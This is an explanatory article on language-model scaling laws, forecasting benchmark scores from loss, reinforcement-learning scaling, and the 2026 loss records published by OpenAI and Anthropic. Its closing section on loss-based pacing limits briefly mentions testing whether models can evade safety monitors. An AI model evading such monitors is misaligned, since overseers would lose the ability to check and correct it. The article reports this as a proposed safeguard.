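Slight bends also occur within the power-law range. Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the lowest loss at each amount of compute and fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the points. The lines differed, so extrapolating from the smallest models would have led to different predictions than extrapolating from larger ones. They left the curvature out of their formula, but noted that the best models for large compute budgets might be even smaller than the formula predicts.

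*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* proposes an equation for curves with more pronounced bends. It joins several power laws smoothly, so the curve has nearly straight segments with different slopes on logarithmic axes. It can describe tasks such as adding numbers with many digits, where performance may hardly change at first and then improve quickly. In the paper's tests, it predicted held-out points well across many tasks. But each additional bend adds parameters to estimate, and a fit can't reveal a bend if all the data lie well before it.

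Repeating the training text is a common reason for a loss curve to bend. The Chinchilla formula treats every token as new, and Hoffmann and colleagues limited their conclusions to models trained on the text only once. A model learns less from a second or tenth reading than from the first, so the loss falls more slowly than the formula predicts. A large enough model may also begin to memorize the text, which can make its predictions on new text worse. The formula can't represent this, because it assumes that more parameters always lower the loss.

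*InfoLaw* (2026) fitted an ordinary power law to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on text of mixed quality with some repetition. The law underestimated the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the error grew with compute. A law that accounted for the text's quality and repetition stayed accurate.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted another law for repeated text to models with only 14 million and 30 million parameters, then used it to predict the losses of models with up to 600 million parameters trained on up to 64 passes through the same text. The predictions were good, so a bend caused by repeated data can be predicted if the small runs also include repetition.

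### Why the exponents have these values

Nobody has derived the measured exponents from theory. Hoffmann and colleagues compared theirs with two theoretical results. For simple two-layer networks, the additional loss from limited size should fall as 1/√N. For the usual training method, the additional loss from limited data should fall at best as 1/√D. If both exponents were one half, the compute exponent would be 2 + 2 = 4, the fourth power that Thompson and colleagues had derived for deep learning in general. The measured exponents are lower, about 0.35, so the refitted formula gives 5.6.

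Hestness and colleagues found that the exponents varied much more between tasks than between model designs for the same task, which suggests that the exponents depend mainly on the data. Some simpler statistical models behave similarly, and Kaplan and colleagues mention that the exponent in these models is roughly one divided by the number of relevant features in the data. A task with more features to learn would then have a smaller exponent and a higher compute exponent, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test this idea on language.

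Errors in a fit can also mislead theorists. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that researchers had already used the published Chinchilla values in theoretical explanations of scaling. The original data exponent of 0.28 was well below the model-size exponent of 0.34, a difference that theorists might try to explain, but the two were nearly equal after the correction. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that even a correct power law doesn't identify the mechanism behind it, because different mechanisms can produce the same curve.

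Hestness and colleagues hoped to increase the data exponent, which would reduce the data needed for every later improvement, but they found no way to do so. They reasoned that a model would have to learn more from each additional example than existing models did. This might require changing the data, for example by filtering out examples from which models learn little.

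## From prediction loss to performance on tasks

Marin forecast the loss of its largest Delphi model to within 0.2%, but that forecast was little help in judging whether the model could fix a bug or pass a chemistry exam. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a test text, and many of them are routine, such as the end of a common phrase or a closing bracket. The few tokens that depend on getting a calculation right hardly affect the average, so two models can have the same loss but differ in what they can do.

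OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), nevertheless argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in predicting text is key to understanding advances in AI. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki reported that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, but that number became known only afterwards. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki's own list of drawbacks includes the distance between loss and evaluations that people can act on.

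### Two steps from compute to a test score

Forecasters often try to bridge this distance in two steps. They predict the loss from compute with a scaling law, then convert the loss into a score on a particular test. Guessing earns 25% on a test with four choices per question, and no score can exceed 100%, so the conversion usually has an S shape. The standard equation is the logistic function:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

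Here L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, and b + a is the highest attainable score. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between b and b + a, and k determines how steeply the score rises.

As an example, take an invented four-choice test with a guessing score of 25%, a ceiling of 95%, a midpoint at a loss of 2.00 and a steepness of 40. The refitted Chinchilla formula supplies the losses:

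| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.141 | 25% |
| 10^23 | 2.032 | 40% |
| 10^24 | 1.960 | 83% |
| 10^25 | 1.912 | 93% |

Each row has ten times the compute of the one before, and the loss falls by a little less each time. The score barely rises above guessing at first, then gains 43 points from one row to the next.

Suppose a laboratory predicts a loss of 2.00 for its next model, and therefore a score of 60%. If the true loss is 1% higher, the score will be 47%, and if it is 1% lower, the score will be 73%. Even a 0.2% error, as small as Marin's, moves the score by about three points. At a loss of 2.141 the curve is nearly flat, so a 1% error changes the score by less than half a point.

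The S-curve is also hard to estimate from small models. With a midpoint of 1.90 and a steepness of 25, the predicted score at 10^22 FLOP is still 25%, but at 10^24 FLOP it is 38% instead of 83%. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 25% by more than a point, so a forecaster can't tell which curve is right from models trained with 10^22 FLOP or less. The forecaster needs at least a few models whose scores have begun to rise.

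*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the method assumes both that the average loss contains enough information to predict performance on every task and that the relationship between the two is logistic. The paper proposes dropping both assumptions and training a neural network to forecast performance from a model's earlier test scores and the probabilities it gives to individual tokens.

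Other researchers keep the two steps but replace the general loss with a loss on the task itself, based on the probability the model gives to the correct answers. This removes the routine tokens from the average. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) objects that such losses require a closed set of answers. They suit a multiple-choice exam better than a programming problem with too many correct solutions to list.

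It may be better to predict accuracy directly from compute, without predicting the loss first. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compared such direct fits with two-step forecasts. The direct fits consistently predicted better, whether they used a simple power law or the bending curve from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, and remained stable over a wider range of compute. In a two-step forecast, any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy, and a steep curve between the two can magnify it. A direct fit avoids this problem but, like any fit, still requires data from the part of the curve where scores are rising.

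### How often test scores follow a clean curve

In early attempts to predict test scores from parameters, data or compute, the relationship was often noisy. In 2024, the researcher David Owen fitted benchmark accuracy directly against compute. An average over many tasks is easier to forecast this way than a single task, because unrelated errors partly cancel. If forecasts for 25 tasks are each off by about 15 points in unrelated ways, the forecast of their average is off by about three. But a developer can't learn from the average which of the 25 abilities the next model will have.

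Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues looked for a way to use public models from many developers. Compute is a poor common scale for these models because some developers get better performance from the same amount. But scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so Ruan and colleagues used the scores to estimate underlying abilities. A forecaster can then relate compute to these abilities, and the abilities to performance on a particular task.

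In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of controlled training runs. They plotted performance against loss and checked whether a simple transformation, such as exponentiating the loss, produced a straight line. It did for only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse as the loss fell, reversed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

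Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between models. They compared two sets of models trained on different collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better than the C4 models at a given loss if the researchers measured loss on C4, but worse if the researchers measured it on computer code. The models' answers were the same in both cases, but the measured losses differed because the collection a model is trained on affects which texts it predicts well.

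However, the 39% comes from one group of training runs, so it isn't a general success rate. A task can also look irregular because the models cover too little of the curve. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the original group but not in a second group of models, whose losses were closer together. CommonsenseQA, by contrast, had a curve that reversed direction in the original group and a clean one in the second. The groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. A forecaster therefore has to check the curve for each test and each training setup.

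In their 2026 experiments with small models, Lourie and colleagues relied on a 2025 result by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and others that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they trained on the same data, even when their sizes, architectures or ways of dividing text into tokens differ. This helps explain the CoQA reversal, where the training data did differ. It also makes loss a reasonable way to choose between two designs trained on the same data, since the one with the lower loss should do better on tasks. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a 2023 finding that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks, so the 2025 result may not always hold. The result is also of limited use to a company that changes its data with every new model.

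Even if models with equal loss have equal abilities, we could not infer from this which abilities a still lower loss will bring. Many of the older tests also used tasks that leading models mastered long ago. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that earlier approaches had not been tested on graduate-level science and olympiad programming, which require long reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the upper limit of scores, too many newer models exceeded their curve on difficult mathematics problems.

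### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well, a pattern researchers call emergence. If emergence is common, a forecaster could see a series of small models fail and have no warning that a somewhat larger one will succeed.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring can create the jump. Suppose a problem has ten steps, the model is equally likely to get each step right, and the answer earns credit only if all ten are right. With a 50% chance per step, the model solves 0.1% of such problems. At 70% it solves about 3%, at 90% about 35% and at 99% about 90%. The score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, even though the model's accuracy on single steps improves throughout. A metric that gives credit for each correct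 step would show the improvement from the beginning.

Multiple-choice tests can hide gradual progress in another way, because the score depends on the wrong options as well as the correct one. A small model might give the correct option a probability of 4% and the most likely wrong option 3%, with the rest going mostly to tokens that aren't answers. A larger model might give the same two options 20% and 25%. The larger model gives the correct option five times the probability, so its loss on that option is considerably lower, but it gets the question wrong where the small model got it right. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict how probability shifts among all the options on each question, which is much harder than predicting the average probability of the correct answers.

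Lourie and colleagues conclude from later work that carefully chosen metrics reduce jumps in performance but don't eliminate them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, for example, linked the appearance of abilities to thresholds in the loss. Such a threshold would help predict when a larger model will acquire an ability, but researchers can't find it using models that haven't reached it.

An all-or-nothing score is often the right measure of usefulness, because a user who needs a working program gains nothing from one that is 90% correct. The jump in usefulness is real even if the skill behind it grew gradually. A forecaster, however, needs a quantity that improves measurably before the jump. In the ten-step example, this could be accuracy per step, or the success rate over many attempts. A success rate of 0.1% would usually produce no successes in 200 attempts but about ten in 10,000. The first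 method requires knowing which steps the task involves, and the second requires the resources to run many attempts.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks are also poorly suited to long-term comparisons because they become too easy. The models of 2026 may all get nearly full marks on a test that separated the models of 2023, and the older models would have scored almost zero on the hardest tests of 2026. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score so that models from different years can be compared.

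The index works much like an IQ score. It treats each model as having one underlying level of ability and each benchmark as having a difficulty and a steepness:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(ability − difficulty)))

where s is the benchmark's steepness. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the available results. An old model and a new one don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as other models connect them by having taken both the older and the newer tests.

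The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 isn't 50% more capable than one that scores 100. Under the index's equation, a given gain in points multiplies the odds of success on any one benchmark by a fixed factor, but a ten-point gain doesn't necessarily have the same practical value at every level. The single scale also hides uneven abilities, since a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in writing can have the same ECI as one with the opposite strengths.

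### GPT-4o and o3

The forecasts from loss described so far all concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, increasingly with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, learn through RL to write long chains of thought before they answer.

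Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, used OpenAI's published losses to show how much this later training matters. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
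| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to RL. GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model, has a loss about 3% lower than GPT-4o's and scores ten points higher. If scores kept rising at that rate as loss fell, a model without RL-trained reasoning would need a loss of about 0.84 to match o3. This is a rough guess from two models, but it gives some idea of how far off a forecast from loss alone would have been.

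Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's capabilities but no upper one. He still calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

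Pachocki and Kaplan interpret the later training differently. Pachocki describes most of the other techniques as harnessing intelligence that comes from pretraining, while Kaplan treats RL as a source of large capability gains in its own right. The scores don't show which interpretation is right, because they would rise whether RL taught o3 new skills or made it better at using what it had already learned. Either way, someone forecasting test scores has to allow for large differences between models with the same pretraining loss.

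The 22 points don't isolate the effect of RL either, because o3 also writes far more tokens before answering than GPT-4o does, and so uses more compute on each question. Epoch AI points out that heavier RL, more compute for running models and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months, around when progress on several measures sped up. One exception was an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no access to tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training hadn't focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the gains from RL depend on how closely a test resembles the training problems, and a forecast based on one benchmark may not apply to another.

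In December 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offered a related hypothesis for why loss and capability indexes can follow different trends. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers think that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Progress in this ability could raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. The timing of capability gains gives the hypothesis some support. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's ECI trend became about twice as steep in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, and suggested that Anthropic had started large-scale RL later.

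### How performance scales with reinforcement learning

In October 2025, Toby Ord argued that RL scales poorly. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, against the compute used for RL, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer the questions. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord estimated that each chart covers about a hundredfold range of compute.

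Using 100 times as much compute for answering raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, Ord calculated, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 fit this estimate fairly well, showing accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

These figures are easier to compare as odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16. Ten times the RL compute therefore doubles the odds, while ten times the compute for answering quadruples them. By this measure RL doesn't look much worse than ordinary training, where Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 2.2 on MMLU-Pro. But the comparison probably makes RL look better than it is, because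 the RL figures come from mathematics problems with checkable answers, which are what reasoning models practise on.

Ord reached a much more pessimistic estimate using a different method. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the pretraining compute. Earlier estimates suggested that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute would take about 1,000 times the compute for answering. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten, six rather than three, a gain the size of one GPT generation would take a million times the RL compute.

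This number is very sensitive to its inputs, because Ord multiplies the number of factors of ten. If RL needed only one and a half times as many factors of ten as answering does, the requirement would be about 30,000 times instead of a million. The ratio comes from a few charts by one company, mostly for one mathematics competition. It also reflects the RL methods of 2024 and 2025, and better methods could lower the compute required, as they have in pretraining.

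Ord's argument about cost is stronger. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, or about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a factor of 5.5. A chart that the AI company xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached this point. Ord concluded that the large gains from RL for little extra compute were close to an end, and that developers would increasingly have to improve performance by letting models think longer. Unlike training, that costs money every time someone uses the model.

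Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view of the last point. A commenter on the post proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. If it does, each hour of human work that a model replaces is getting more expensive. Otherwise, the gains in task length are keeping up with the cost of longer thinking.

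Events in 2026 also weakened one of Ord's premises, that pretraining had stalled. This was a fair description of OpenAI at the time, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that pretraining had improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Progress also didn't require enormous training runs. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Ord may still be right about how much more RL compute improves performance with fixed methods, but the methods have changed.

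## Training loss at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can predict the loss of a single planned model to within a fraction of a percent. A company's progress over several years is harder to predict, because it also depends on how much compute the company buys, how quickly its methods improve and whether its large training runs succeed. Until November 2026, outsiders had little data to test such predictions, because AI companies rarely publish the losses of their leading models.

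On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5. It covers the company's base models, which are models after pretraining but before RL. Pachocki acknowledged that the numbers show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures across the industry more urgent.

All the models predicted the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. The chart gives their log-perplexity, another name for the loss. It uses natural logarithms, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92.

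overfeed.news and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) report some of the values. The last column converts each loss back into a typical probability for the correct token.

| Model | Released | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 | 42% |
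| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% |

OpenAI's training loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely changed for almost three years, except in the larger GPT-4.5. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 by this measure, and steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes this record as confirmation that pretraining is still improving. OpenAI's models did plateau for most of that time, but the fall in loss in 2026 shows that pretraining as a method had not reached its limit.

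### The old trend and the size of the miss

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra and Denain at METR fitted two connected line segments to the losses against the models' release dates. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year on the first segment and by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, after a break in February 2026. Their chart also shows an internal OpenAI model that they left out of the fit.

Someone who had extended the first segment to late November 2026 would have missed by about 0.10. To see this, suppose that the line stood at 0.89 in February, a reasonable guess because GPT-5.2 was near GPT-4's 0.91 and GPT-5.5 near GPT-4.5's 0.876. Nine months later, the two segments give

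earlier line: 0.89 − 0.75 × 0.022 ≈ 0.87

later line: 0.89 − 0.75 × 0.156 ≈ 0.77

A different starting loss would shift both numbers equally and leave the gap at 0.10. OpenAI's model typically gives the correct token a probability of 46%, compared with the 42% predicted by the old trend. At the old rate, the loss would have reached 0.77 in mid-2031.

The ratio of 7.1 is less dependable than the gap of 0.10 because its denominator is very small. The first segment falls by about 0.09 from 2022 through 2025, almost all of it from the step between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A line starting at GPT-4 would be nearly flat, and the ratio could be several times larger. Techkoll reports that METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. With the earlier rate fixed at 0.022 a year, that range puts the gap between 0.05 and 0.15.

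The break is also based on few models. METR had 13 losses, most of them from before February 2026. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses within 0.002 of one another, which suggests that OpenAI built all three on the same, or nearly the same, pretrained model. If so, three points on the chart come from one pretraining run, and the later release dates of o1 and o3 make the flat stretch look better supported than it is.

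### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI concedes that its held-out data set is small. Every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy sample lowers all the losses without changing the trend. The sample could still favor some models, for instance if it contained a lot of code in a style that was more common in newer models' training data.

Another doubt, raised by *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI used one called cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to o200k with GPT-4o. The loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that divides the same code into fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict and raises the loss even if the model is just as good. If o200k needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on GPT-4's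 scale.

An uncorrected change of tokenizer would have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The old trend would then be steeper than METR's line, and the break smaller. But such a change wouldn't explain the drop in 2026. To lower the loss from 0.87 to 0.77 on its own, a new tokenizer would have to split the code into about 13% more tokens, whereas GPT-4o's loss would have been raised by splitting it into fewer.

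Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the whole curve was a measurement artifact. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this but doesn't rule it out, given how little held-out data there is. Ord also objected that recent models are trained with more emphasis on code, so their losses on code may have fallen faster than their losses on other text.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on this point from 19 reasoning models whose base models anyone can download. Ivanov measured the base models' losses on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous mix, using only texts newer than the models' training data and adjusting for differences in tokenizers. The three losses correlated strongly, and Ivanov's main result was almost the same with any of them. That makes Ord's objection less worrying for models in general, but OpenAI could still have greatly increased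 the share of code in its training data around the start of 2026.

Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a break at the corresponding time, although METR would have expected one if lower loss reflects greater intelligence. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI. At that rate, the fall in loss since February 2026 would have added about 40 points, whereas the frontier trend that Ivanov cites from Epoch AI is 16.6 points a year, or about 12 in nine months. The rate inferred from the two GPT models may be wrong, and METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens could account for some of the gap. But a forecaster who knew only the new losses in advance would probably have overestimated the scores.

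### Why a slowdown seemed more likely

Cotra and Denain point out that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, not an acceleration. If effective compute grows by the same factor g every year, and the part of the loss above the floor has a compute exponent a, then

yearly fall in loss ≈ (loss − floor) × ln(g) / a

The term in brackets shrinks as the loss approaches the floor, so if effective compute grows at a steady rate, the loss falls by less each year. For example, with an invented floor of 0.50, a starting loss of 0.90, the exponent of 5.6 from the refitted Chinchilla formula, and twelvefold annual growth in effective compute, the loss falls by 0.14 in the first year, 0.09 in the second and 0.06 in the third. Even a straight line on METR's chart would require growth in effective compute to speed up.

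For the line to become seven times as steep, effective compute has to grow far faster than before. The same formula gives an idea of how much faster, with the loss at 0.89 at the break:

| Assumed curve | Yearly growth before the break | Yearly growth after the break |
|---|---|---|
| No floor, exponent 20 | 1.6-fold | 43-fold |
| Floor 0.50, exponent 5.6 | 1.3-fold | 14-fold |
| Floor 0.60, exponent 5.6 | 1.4-fold | 47-fold |
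| Floor 0.65, exponent 5.6 | 1.5-fold | about 150-fold |

These figures are rough. The exponents come from experiments on general text, and the exponents for OpenAI's code may differ. Nobody outside the company can estimate the floor either, except that it must be below 0.68 if Pachocki is right that models will enter a window of about 0.68 to 0.70.

The growth rates before February 2026, in the first column, are as surprising as the later ones in the second. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's compute grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms add a threefold gain, for a combined twelvefold a year. In every row of the table, the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models grew much more slowly than that until February 2026. With a floor of 0.50, it grew only slightly faster than twelvefold a year afterwards, so the slow growth before the break would be what needs explaining.

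### Explanations for the break

OpenAI may have used much more compute. Its chart plots the losses against dates, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs. The industry's usual fourfold yearly growth in compute is too slow to account for any row of the table by itself. A company could increase its training compute faster for a short time if it had spent years buying chips without using them in a large pretraining run.

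Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so larger training runs can't have been the main cause of its progress. Faisal concludes that algorithmic progress outpaced the growth in compute. The same may not be true of OpenAI.

Better methods and data are another possibility. To compare the two, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models on every combination of recipe and dataset, with up to 10^19 FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than comparing their loss, because a model's loss on any fixed text depends partly on how closely its training data resemble that text.

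By 2025, better data had reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, that is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Gains at this pace couldn't have caused the break on their own. But they may be larger for large models, as they were when the Transformer replaced the LSTM, and companies may have better data than the public collections. A change in the data could also lower the loss on OpenAI's code by more than it improves the model overall. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous details that may bring further gains.

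Some people attribute faster progress to AI systems that help with AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) estimates that AI labor has already made research about twice as fast, and that a shortage of compute for experiments has not held it back. Davidson also attributes part of the recent speed-up to progress having become easier to make, for example through RL.

Doubling the speed of research would not be enough to explain METR's ratio. If better algorithms normally cut the compute needed by a factor of three a year, research at twice the speed would cut it by a factor of nine. With compute still growing fourfold, effective compute would grow 36-fold a year instead of 12-fold, and the loss would fall about 1.4 times as fast. Pachocki also expects the largest effect to come later. According to the post, an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably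 come as soon as 2027, and Lorica takes this to include discoveries made with AI's help.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation based on public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it had a new model with the internal name Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is close to METR's break. gw proposes that OpenAI first solved its problems with pretraining, then applied two years of ordinary research by humans, and then used compute it had in reserve for a few quick increases in scale. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be enough for this, because outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months.

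gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its analysis. The arithmetic is favorable. Two years of algorithmic progress at a factor of three a year amount to a factor of nine. On a twentieth-power curve, that lowers the loss from 0.89 to about 0.80. Less than a doubling of compute covers the remaining distance to 0.77. The explanation also accounts for the long flat stretch before 2026, which a sudden improvement in algorithms or in AI assistance does not.

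The weakness of the backlog explanation is that OpenAI's flat losses are both the reason for proposing it and the main evidence for it. gw doesn't claim to know that it is true, and it doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, AI assistance might have helped OpenAI fix its pretraining problems. nostalgebraist makes a similar argument about the two companies' ECI trends. People credit coding agents with Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025, but nobody credited them with OpenAI's in 2024, when agents were much weaker. If AI assistance were the main cause, both companies' trends should have sped up at about the same time.

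Future losses will distinguish these explanations only slowly. If METR's steeper line continues, OpenAI's loss will reach 0.70 around May 2027. If the backlog is exhausted and effective compute grows twelvefold a year from now on, a twentieth-power curve reaches 0.70 around September. The delay between training a model and releasing it can easily exceed the roughly four months between those dates. Each model's training compute and the date its pretraining ended would be more informative, as would losses on several kinds of text, measured per character so that the tokenizer doesn't matter. According to *Don't Worry About the Vase*, METR's Ajeya Cotra wanted comparable records from other companies, and Anthropic soon provided one.

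### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. The lowest loss is from its most capable internally deployed system, which is not a released product.

The heights of the two companies' curves can't be compared to tell which company has the better model, because Anthropic measured its losses on its own data, and some code is easier to predict. The same model might have a loss of 0.5 on a file full of standard commands and 1.0 on an unusual algorithm. The tokenizers also differ, so two equally good models could have different losses per token even on identical code.

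Comparing the slopes in loss per year is only slightly more reliable. If Anthropic's tokenizer divided code into 10% fewer tokens than OpenAI's, all of Anthropic's losses per token would be about 11% higher, and so would its yearly improvement. The ratio between a company's slopes before and after a break avoids this problem because the unit cancels out. The ratio still depends on the text, since a data set with a higher minimum loss leaves less room for improvement.

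According to Techkoll's account of METR's comparison, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

This fits gw's explanation fairly well, because a company whose pretraining never stalled would have no backlog to release. But it doesn't explain Anthropic's smaller acceleration, which AI assistance or better data could have caused. With only two companies and a few models from each since the start of 2026, the evidence suggests a large effect specific to OpenAI, though both companies may also share a smaller one.

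### Loss as a shared limit on development

Pachocki published the record partly to propose that companies use loss to control the pace of AI development. Each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a milestone.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while and said he hoped the field would agree on limits. Cotra called loss a natural metric for many such schemes. Another METR employee, speaking personally, preferred a limit on loss to one on compute, because much of the recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A compute limit would miss those gains, which lower the loss however the company achieves them. Companies can also forecast a model's loss from small runs,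 so they could tell before an expensive training run whether it would cross the limit.

Kaplan agrees that companies should share their losses but objects to a limit based on them alone. The loss leaves out the gains from RL, such as much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Faisal notes that a limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. According to oaoage, Kaplan also warns that developers can shift the number by changing the training mix or the test format. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable.

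A limit could also change what companies work on. Kaplan expects they would put more effort into RL, which may be more dangerous. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss by predicting the ECI of the 19 open models from the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the leading open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov adds that this might still be better than doing nothing, or even the right amount of slowing.

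Kaplan would instead track a capability index measured after RL, direct tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results on models that outsiders can't use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately proposed that after training a model that advances the frontier, companies wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. In late November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improving AI.

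## Turning a compute exponent into a date

A compute exponent gives a date only when combined with growth rates for compute and efficiency. Forecasters who fit a trend directly to release dates implicitly rely on the same rates, because the trend's slope combines them.

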